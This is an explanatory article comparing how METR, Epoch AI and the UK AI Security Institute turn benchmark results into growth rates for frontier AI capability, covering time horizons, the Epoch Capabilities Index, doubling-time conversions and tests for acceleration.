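# Why independent measures agree on the speed of AI progress but not on the order of individual models

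## The three series and how each turns test results into a growth rate

Three of the organisations that measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) each score models from many developers on a single scale and publish a growth rate for the capability of the best models. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research non-profit, Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects test results, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Their tests differ considerably, but their growth rates are close for some periods. The order of individual models is much less settled, because the estimated gap between two models released a few months apart can shrink, widen or reverse depending on the tasks, the software around the model or the statistical method.

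Each organisation calculates its growth rate in two stages. It first turns each model's test results into a single number, then fits a line through those numbers against the models' release dates. The three organisations differ mostly in the first stage.

### METR: difficulty in human working time

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

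Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 tasks come from the HCAST collection, take from one minute to 30 hours, and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection, counted as eight hours each.

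Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempted most of these tasks under timed conditions, making over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two people, the square root of the product of their times), which suits data where one person often takes several times as long as another. Researchers estimated the length of tasks without a usable human time, and these estimates matter more for longer tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, of which only 5 have lengths based on human times.

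METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands on a computer and read the results. The model gets several attempts at each task, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. It then fits a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

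p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the chance that the model succeeds. For each model, METR estimates h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2. Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β.

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 1 has odds of 120/30, or four to one, on a 30-minute task, which is an 80% chance of success. On an eight-hour task, its odds are one to four, or a 20% chance. With the same horizon but β = 2, it would have a 94% chance on the short task and a 6% chance on the long one.

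METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. A model tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. It fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons unless METR also changes the tasks or the method.

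The 80% horizon needs no second fit. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The invented model's 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes. With β = 0.8 it would be about 21 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the same formula gives a β between roughly 0.8 and 1. If β were the same for every model, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two would grow at the same rate. If newer models have steeper curves than older ones, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon.

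A model with a two-hour horizon averages about a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeds every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, fails every time on around a third, and has mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans is a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, so a model's horizon depends on which tasks of a given length are in the suite.

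The suite also leaves out a great deal of ordinary work because its tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues list what is missing: other agents to deal with, scarce resources, surroundings that change on their own, and single mistakes that ruin the whole effort. Models did worse on tasks with more of these "messy" features than task length alone would predict. The human times also come from people new to the material. When the team tried a handful of real issues from its own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work for a capable newcomer than for an insider.

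### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage is a regression, a line that comes as close as possible to a set of points. For each model METR takes the logarithm of the 50% horizon and the date on which the developer announced the model, and fits

log h = a + b × (release date)

by ordinary least squares, which chooses a and b so that the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to as little as possible. The slope b is the growth rate. A quantity whose natural logarithm rises by b each year doubles whenever that logarithm has risen by ln 2, about 0.693, so

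doubling time = ln 2 / b.

Suppose three models come out at yearly intervals with horizons of 15, 40 and 60 minutes. The natural logarithms are 2.71, 3.69 and 4.09. The least-squares slope is 0.693 a year, so the doubling time is one year. The fitted line passes through about 16.5, 33 and 66 minutes on the three release dates, so it misses all three models, the middle one by the most. The slope summarizes the whole set, and we can know it fairly well while being unsure about each model.

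Using the logarithm assumes that the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Kwa and colleagues compared this exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola for models from 2019 to 2025. The exponential fitted far better, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. The pace could still have changed during those years, but with only 12 leading models, they thought curves with more parameters would be likely to fit the noise.

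### Epoch AI: difficulty inferred from the scores

Epoch AI does without human times altogether. Its raw material is benchmarks, standard tests on which a model's score is the share of the questions or tasks it gets right. No single benchmark lasts long enough to measure years of progress, and many pairs of models have never sat the same one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved both problems by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time:

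score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The formula can put results from separate tests on one scale. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and model A scores 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Inverting the formula puts A 2.20 units above the easy benchmark and 0.85 below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are 3.04 units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 60%, which puts it 0.41 above that benchmark and 1.25 above model A. The formula then predicts that B would score about 97% on the easy benchmark.

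No set of values fits every real score, so Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and dropped any model with three scores or fewer. Epoch AI uses the same method with newer data, now from 41 benchmarks, to produce the published series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because all the values are fitted together, adding a benchmark or a model can change an older model's score even if that model has no new results.

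The scale that comes out has no natural zero and no natural unit. Add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, and each difference C − D is what it was before, so every predicted score is too. Double all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes, and again nothing observable changes. Somebody has to fix two points by decree, much as the freezing and boiling of water fix the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and the slope of one old benchmark, WinoGrande. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which amounts to

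ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The scale is built so that a ten-point rise is the same step in capability anywhere on it. Ratios between scores have no useful meaning, so a score of 150 should not be read as "15% more" than 130.

Both formulas come from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. METR's log h corresponds to Epoch's C, and METR's log t to D. An ECI score therefore behaves like the logarithm of a horizon, so Epoch can fit a straight line to the scores without transforming them. The slope is in points per year rather than a doubling time, so comparing it with METR's rate requires a further conversion.

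The important difference is how METR and Epoch measure difficulty. METR uses the time a task takes humans, and accepts that this is an imperfect stand-in for what models find hard. Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own results, which avoids that problem but makes each model's score depend on how other models did. Epoch's method also assumes that one number can capture a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues openly say is false. The errors of the fit show where this assumption holds less well. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A highly specialised model can get a low index score and still be very good at its speciality.

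The underlying scores also vary in quality. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes other scores from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, where the scaffold may vary from model to model. Epoch acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results to report and may tune models towards well-known benchmarks. Its own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce selective reporting but do much less about tuning, since a model tuned to a benchmark will do well on it whoever runs the test.

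### AISI: a horizon for cyber tasks

AISI's series is a time horizon like METR's, but it covers a narrower subject and uses a stricter success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a "narrow cyber suite" in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses in a self-contained target, such as by taking apart a compiled program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite.

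AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, where tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write. The limit keeps results comparable over time, since a model with more tokens can try more approaches before it has to stop. It also lowers horizon estimates, which rose meaningfully when AISI allowed more tokens in separate work on test budgets. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit may lower their estimates more than those of older models. The growth rate from this series therefore applies to a fixed and rather modest token budget.

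The suite leaves out long, multi-step attacks. AISI tests those separately on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from an initial foothold. It allows up to 100 million tokens on these tests. In May 2026 AISI had only two ranges, too few to estimate a horizon. Neither the narrow tasks nor the ranges include active defenders.

In the second stage, AISI fits an exponential curve to the 80% horizons, so its doubling time has the same meaning as METR's, though the two are based on different skills and success rates.

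### Which models the line goes through

Each of the three draws its main trend line through frontier models only. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones, so a line through every scored model would partly track how many cheap models came out in a given year. Most trend lines use record-setting models, which scored higher than every earlier model when they were released. Ho and colleagues use the models that were state of the art at release, and AISI uses the most capable models at any given time. Of the 14 models that METR re-measured for version 1.1, 11 counted as state of the art.

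This rule makes the line depend on a model's score in two ways, because the score determines both whether the model gets a point and how high that point sits. If a model scores too high through luck with the tasks, it may enter as a record and keep out a later model that was actually slightly better.

A model also has to be tested before it can set a record. In mid-2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. Two organisations can therefore fit lines to different sets of models over the same months.

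### How sure the numbers are

METR and AISI both express their uncertainty with a bootstrap interval, which estimates how much the result would have varied with a different sample of tasks and attempts. METR draws task families at random from its own suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task the same way, then refits the horizon to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, calculated the slope of the trend line each time, and took the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval. AISI does the same with 1,000 resamples of tasks and runs.

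The intervals for single models are wide. METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks, so running the same tasks again would change the estimate much less than choosing different ones.

The bootstrap only resamples what is already in the suite, so if all the tasks are cleaner than real work, the interval doesn't account for the difference. It also doesn't account for errors in the human times, which are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

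Epoch's error bars come from a different procedure. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the error of the whole fit had grown by 5%, and reported the distance. This measures how tightly the existing scores constrain the estimate of that model's capability. It does not simulate a new set of benchmarks, so comparing the length of an Epoch error bar with that of a METR interval does not show which series is more reliable.

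### When a test runs out of difficulty

Every test reaches saturation at some level of ability, when models solve nearly all of its tasks and their scores no longer show how capable they are. On the S-shaped curve with α = 1, the step in capability from a score of 97% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 75%. On a test of 100 questions, the first step is a difference of two correct answers and the second a difference of 25, so a couple of badly worded questions could produce or hide the first step.

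A test designer can postpone this only by accepting noisier results. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on test design, illustrates the trade-off with a fixed stock of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models finely within a narrow band of ability but hardly at all outside it. If they vary from easy to very hard, the test covers a wide band, but the results are noisy because few questions bear on any one level.

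AISI's suite had reached this point by May 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because success rates are so high that there is no task length in the suite at which the models start to fail.

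METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. When a model fails few of the long tasks, its results on easy tasks have more influence on the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

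Epoch designed its index to address this problem. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and the joint scale lets harder benchmarks take over from saturated ones. This works less well when a very hard benchmark first appears. Most models score close to zero on it, where scores change as little with ability as they do near the top of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit likely overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks somewhat until more models do well on them.

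## Putting the published growth rates on one scale

METR reports doubling times in days and AISI in months, while Epoch AI reports points per year on its index. Days convert easily to months, at about 30.4 days per month. Anything that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth per year and an eight-month doubling time means 2.8-fold growth. Index points are harder to convert because the conversion depends on a choice of how many points count as one doubling.

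The table lists the main published rates in their original units, with METR's figures also converted from days to months. "Reasoning models" are models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

| Series | Period | Success rate | Models in the line | Growth rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
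| METR, version 1.1 tasks (older tasks for models before 2023) | 2019 to November 2025 | 50% | State of the art at release | Doubles every 196.5 days (6.5 months) | 162–223 days on the older tasks |
| METR, version 1.1 tasks | From 2023 | 50% | State of the art at release | 130.8 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| METR, version 1.1 tasks | From 2024 | 50% | State of the art at release | 88.6 days (2.9 months) | None given |
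| METR, older tasks | From 2023 | 50% | State of the art at release | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| METR, older tasks | From 2024 | 50% | State of the art at release | 108.9 days (3.6 months) | None given |
| AISI cyber, November 2025 estimate | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | Best model so far | 8 months | AISI calls it an upper bound |
| AISI cyber, February 2026 estimate | From late 2024 | 80% | Best model so far, before Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 months | 4.1–5.0 months when any one model is left out |
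| AISI's refit of METR's horizons | From o1-preview | 80% | Frontier models without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | – |
| AISI's refit of METR's horizons | From o1-preview | 80% | Frontier models with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | – |
| Epoch AI, ECI | December 2021 to April 2024 | Does not apply | Record-setting models | 8.3 points a year | 6–11 points (90%) |
| Epoch AI, ECI | April 2024 to December 2025 | Does not apply | Record-setting models | 15.5 points a year | 13–18 points (90%) |
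| Epoch AI, ECI | September 2024 to June 2026 | Does not apply | Record-setting reasoning models | 14 points a year | – |
| Epoch AI, ECI | March 2023 to February 2025 | Does not apply | Record-setting non-reasoning models | 6 points a year | – |

METR and AISI have both published newer evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. The same article gives the original METR plot a doubling time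 of four months. METR's first published figure was seven months, and four is closer to its later estimate for the period since 2023, a distinction that is easily lost when a rate is repeated without its period.

AISI's latest statement came in December 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and seeing no evidence of a coming slowdown. The result suggests that the 4.7-month estimate may be out of date, but calculating a new growth rate would require scores for earlier models on the same test.

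### How the start date changes METR's rate

METR's estimates for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024 put growth in the 50% horizon at about 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times a year. The three estimates come from overlapping sets of models. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would reach 13 hours at the slowest rate and 300 hours at the fastest.

The trend lines starting in 2023 and 2024 differ largely because of one flat stretch. In METR's January 2026 table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has 3.6. The line from 2023 includes those eight months of almost no progress, while the line from 2024 begins near GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024 and which METR put at about 5 minutes on the new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. Between these two models, the horizon doubled six times in about 560 days, or once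 every 93 days, which is close to METR's figure of 89 days.

Starting the fit even later gives a still slower rate. METR's table has four record-setting models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, o3 at 121, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. A least-squares line through the logarithms of those four horizons gives a doubling time of 120 days, or 4.0 months. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew twelvefold in 287 days, which is a doubling every 80 days. These are rough estimates from very few models, and the interval for GPT-4o's horizon runs from 3 to 10 minutes, but they suggest that fast growth in 2024 and early 2025 accounts for much of METR's 89-day doubling time.

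One possible reason for the steep slope since 2024 is that doubling the time horizon took less improvement in the models then than it does now. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, while outside that range the relationship is close to linear. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of the best models were moving through this range in 2024. If Fithian is right, part of the steep slope reflects the tasks METR happened to have at those lengths.

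METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024, which is based on a small number of models. METR had already suggested in its original report that time horizons might be doubling every three to five months from 2024 onward, but it had only six data points, as noted in the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Determining whether the later data show a real change of pace needs a proper statistical test.

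Changing the tasks has a smaller effect than changing the start date. When METR moved to version 1.1, its doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for older models went down while those for recent models went up. METR describes the new rate as 20% more rapid, which is about how much the doubling time fell, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. Over the full period since 2019, the doubling time did not change, though METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which determine where the trend line starts.

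METR notes that the new rate since 2023 lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak support, because the interval allows for the variation that an entirely new set of tasks would bring, but the two suites share 155 tasks, 53 of them revised.

The human completion times matter even less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's whole calculation, including failed human attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By comparison, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it by more than half.

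### Why METR's results give both 89 days and 4.2 months

To compare its cyber series with METR's, AISI fitted a line to METR's published horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 128 days. That is 44% longer than METR's estimate of 89 days, although both figures come from METR's measurements.

The two lines differ in several ways. AISI's starts with o1-preview in September 2024, so it leaves out GPT-4o and much of the steep early climb. AISI's line also ends later. METR published its table in January 2026 and added models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 before AISI's comparison in May, according to the update log on METR's tracker. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected the measurements. AISI used the 80% horizon, while METR used the 50% horizon.

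AISI did not publish how much each difference contributes. The start date seems to contribute the most, since the four 2025 models alone give a doubling time of about 4.0 months at the 50% level, without changing the success rate or adding newer models. The success rate probably contributes little, because METR describes its 50% and 80% trends as very similar, and AISI's November 2025 estimate for cyber tasks was eight months at both levels.

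The choice of success rate affects the horizon itself much more than its growth rate. An 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon is two to 2.6 doublings behind it. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length eight to ten months after the 50% horizon. Two organisations that agree exactly on the growth rate could therefore give dates that far apart for when models will reach a one-day task, because they chose different success rates.

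### Which models count

AISI's refit allows a fair comparison because both trend lines start in late 2024 and use the 80% horizon. The doubling time is 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's broader software tasks. AISI's doubling time would have looked 60% longer than METR's if AISI had compared it with METR's 89-day figure, and about a quarter shorter if it had used METR's rate since 2019.

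To check whether one model explained the 4.7-month doubling time, AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The first and last models have the most influence on the slope, and with so few models, one lucky score at either end could have changed the rate a lot. AISI's check makes that explanation unlikely. But every refit uses the same tasks and the same estimates of human time, so an error in those would affect all of them, and the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval.

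The check also stops before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did far better than the 4.7-month trend predicts. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In METR's data, adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. AISI gives no matching figure for its series, so the close agreement between the two series applies only to models before Mythos Preview.

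AISI's earlier change from eight months to 4.7 months needs similar care. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the eight-month figure, which covers models from early 2023 to mid-2025 and uses experts' estimates for the length of every task. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024 and rests partly on measured human times. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, and it may well be one, but the later start and the different way of determining task lengths could have produced some of it.

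Epoch's figures also depend on the choice of models. Its slower rate is 8.3 points a year in one analysis, which covers all record-setting models up to April 2024, and 6 in the other, which covers only non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then non-reasoning models were no longer at the frontier. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, while o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The rate of 6 points a year therefore applies only to non-reasoning models, not to the whole field before reasoning models arrived.

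Using only record-setting models also means that a period without a new record doesn't affect the fitted slope until the next record is set. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the extended trend line stood at 164.5. The slope excludes those two months because the fitted line stops at the last record. The effect is small here, since Epoch's data contain a longer gap between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the period used to calculate the newest rate always ends with a record.

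Public series may lag behind the models developers already have. In November 2026 METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after more than two months of access to its internal data. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included newer, unreleased models. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. METR's report covers one company, so its ratio can't simply be applied to the trend across all developers.

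### Converting index points into doublings

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the index. If the index rises by r points a year and k points make one doubling, then

doubling time in months = 12 × k / r.

With k = 5, a rate of 15 points a year gives 4.0 months, 14 points gives 4.3, and the earlier rate of about 8 points gives 7.5. Epoch's 90% interval for the period after April 2024, 13 to 18 points a year, becomes 3.3 to 4.6 months. These figures appear to strongly support METR and AISI, since the recent ones almost exactly match AISI's refit of METR's data.

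The research behind the index contains a more precise version of the rule. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and used the rest to check it. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is the capability score on their original scale. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the horizon to double, C has to rise by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart on the ECI, are 0.84 units apart on this scale, so a doubling comes to about 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch's rule of 5.

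Ho and colleagues also estimated that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. In the main text, they describe this as a doubling time of "around 5 months", but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4. The footnote's figure follows from the formula, since e^(3.69 × 0.55) is 7.6, and growth of 7.6 times a year means a doubling every 4.1 months. A five-month doubling time would need growth of only 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% interval. People could therefore cite the paper as separate support for either a four-month or a five-month doubling time.

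### Why the converted rate was bound to match

However, the rule for converting ECI points into doublings was derived from METR's own results. A rule fitted to the same models over the same period will give back roughly whatever doubling time METR measured. Suppose METR's horizons had doubled only every ten months while the ECI still rose by 15 points a year. Epoch would have found that each doubling corresponded to 12.5 points, and the formula would have given 12 × 12.5 / 15 = 10 months.

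The size of the ECI slope doesn't support the comparison either, because it depends on two scores that Epoch chose to fix. If Epoch had put GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, the recent slope would be 30 points a year, the conversion rule would be 10 points per doubling, and the converted doubling time would still be four months. Epoch warns that only relative changes in the slope are meaningful, not its absolute value.

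The match isn't guaranteed in every detail, because the rule is an average over many models and METR has since changed its tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.2 ECI points apart. On METR's older tasks, their time horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings, or 5.2 ECI points per doubling. On the version 1.1 tasks, their horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings, or 4.1 points per doubling. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, the doubling time is 4.1 months on the older tasks and 3.3 months on the version 1.1 tasks. The change of tasks therefore speeds up the converted rate by a fifth or more, even though the ECI stays the same.

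The number of points per doubling also varies along the scale. On METR's older tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only 2.3 points per doubling. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, each doubling took about 7 points. These two numbers are rough because individual scores are uncertain, but they fit Fithian's analysis, which would predict fewer points per doubling below 30 minutes than above it. A single rule of 5 points per doubling is therefore too high for early 2024 and too low for the period after it. At 7 points per doubling, a rate of 15 points a year means a doubling every 5.6 months.

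Converted horizons also share the limits of METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's horizons from ECI scores greatly overstates the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. His objection to reading a converted score as a length of real work would apply even if METR's series and the ECI agreed perfectly.

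Two comparisons between METR and the ECI do provide new information. The first keeps the launch rule fixed and checks how well it predicts later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores 5 points above GPT-5, so the rule predicts one doubling of GPT-5's time horizon, from 214 minutes to about 7 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, which is 1.7 times the prediction but well within the uncertainty for a single model near the top of METR's suite. A convincing test would need several later models, and METR's older tasks can no longer measure the strongest of them reliably.

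The second is to compare when the two series bend and by how much. Multiplying every ECI score by a constant can't change the date of a bend or the ratio between the slopes before and after it. If 5 points always made one doubling, the two series would speed up at the same time and by the same factor. Epoch puts the ECI's bend in April 2024, with a speed-up of about 90%, and METR's in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

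## Testing whether progress sped up in 2024 and 2025

A line with a bend always fits a set of points at least as well as a straight line, because the bend can be zero. Finding a bend in April or October 2024 is therefore weak evidence by itself that progress sped up. The bend has to improve the fit by more than chance would or, better, help predict scores that weren't used in the fit.

### Fitting a line with a bend

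Epoch AI's bent line adds one term to an ordinary straight trend line:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ).

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ, the slope is b + c. The two segments meet at τ, so the line can change slope there but can't jump.

Epoch AI fitted a line whose slope changes at one date to the 17 record-setting models among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted the line by least squares for each, and kept the date that gave the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope after that date is 1.85 times the slope before it, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

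Epoch tested whether the bend improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters, using two standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both start from how badly the line fits. AIC then adds 2 for every fitted parameter, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of data points, here about 2.8. The bent line has four parameters and the straight line has two, but the bent line still had the better (lower) scores, 43.6 to 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 to 50.4 on BIC. Epoch converts those gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a bend. When it redrew the record-setting models at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

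This is fairly good evidence that the slope changed, but much weaker evidence of when or by how much. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. The 40% speed-up that Epoch found in METR's horizons, with a break in October 2024, is therefore compatible in size with the 90% speed-up it found in the ECI.

Epoch also compared the bent line only with a straight one. If progress had been speeding up gradually, a bent line would still fit better than a straight one, and the best breakpoint would fall somewhere in the middle of the data. The April 2024 breakpoint could therefore appear even if nothing special happened then.

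### Predicting scores the curve hasn't seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing eight curves on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on the version 1.1 tasks. Epoch built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, using a formula like the ECI's but applied to individual questions. The fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that scores how accurately a model's program classifies data.

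The simplest of the eight curves Epoch tried was a single straight line. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. A third was a line with an optional breakpoint. The other five steepen smoothly. The mildest steepens only logarithmically, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date.

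Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to only the early data, which for the ECI meant scores up to June 2024, and used it to predict later scores. Then it added one more observation, refitted the curve, predicted again, and continued through the series. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months. A curve that fits random noise in the earlier scores does badly on this test, because the noise in the later scores is different.

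A burst of releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch repeated the exercise with four ways of preparing the data. One used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in a value for every day between records. Epoch also left out observations, singly or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would fit best. The broad conclusions held in all of these checks.

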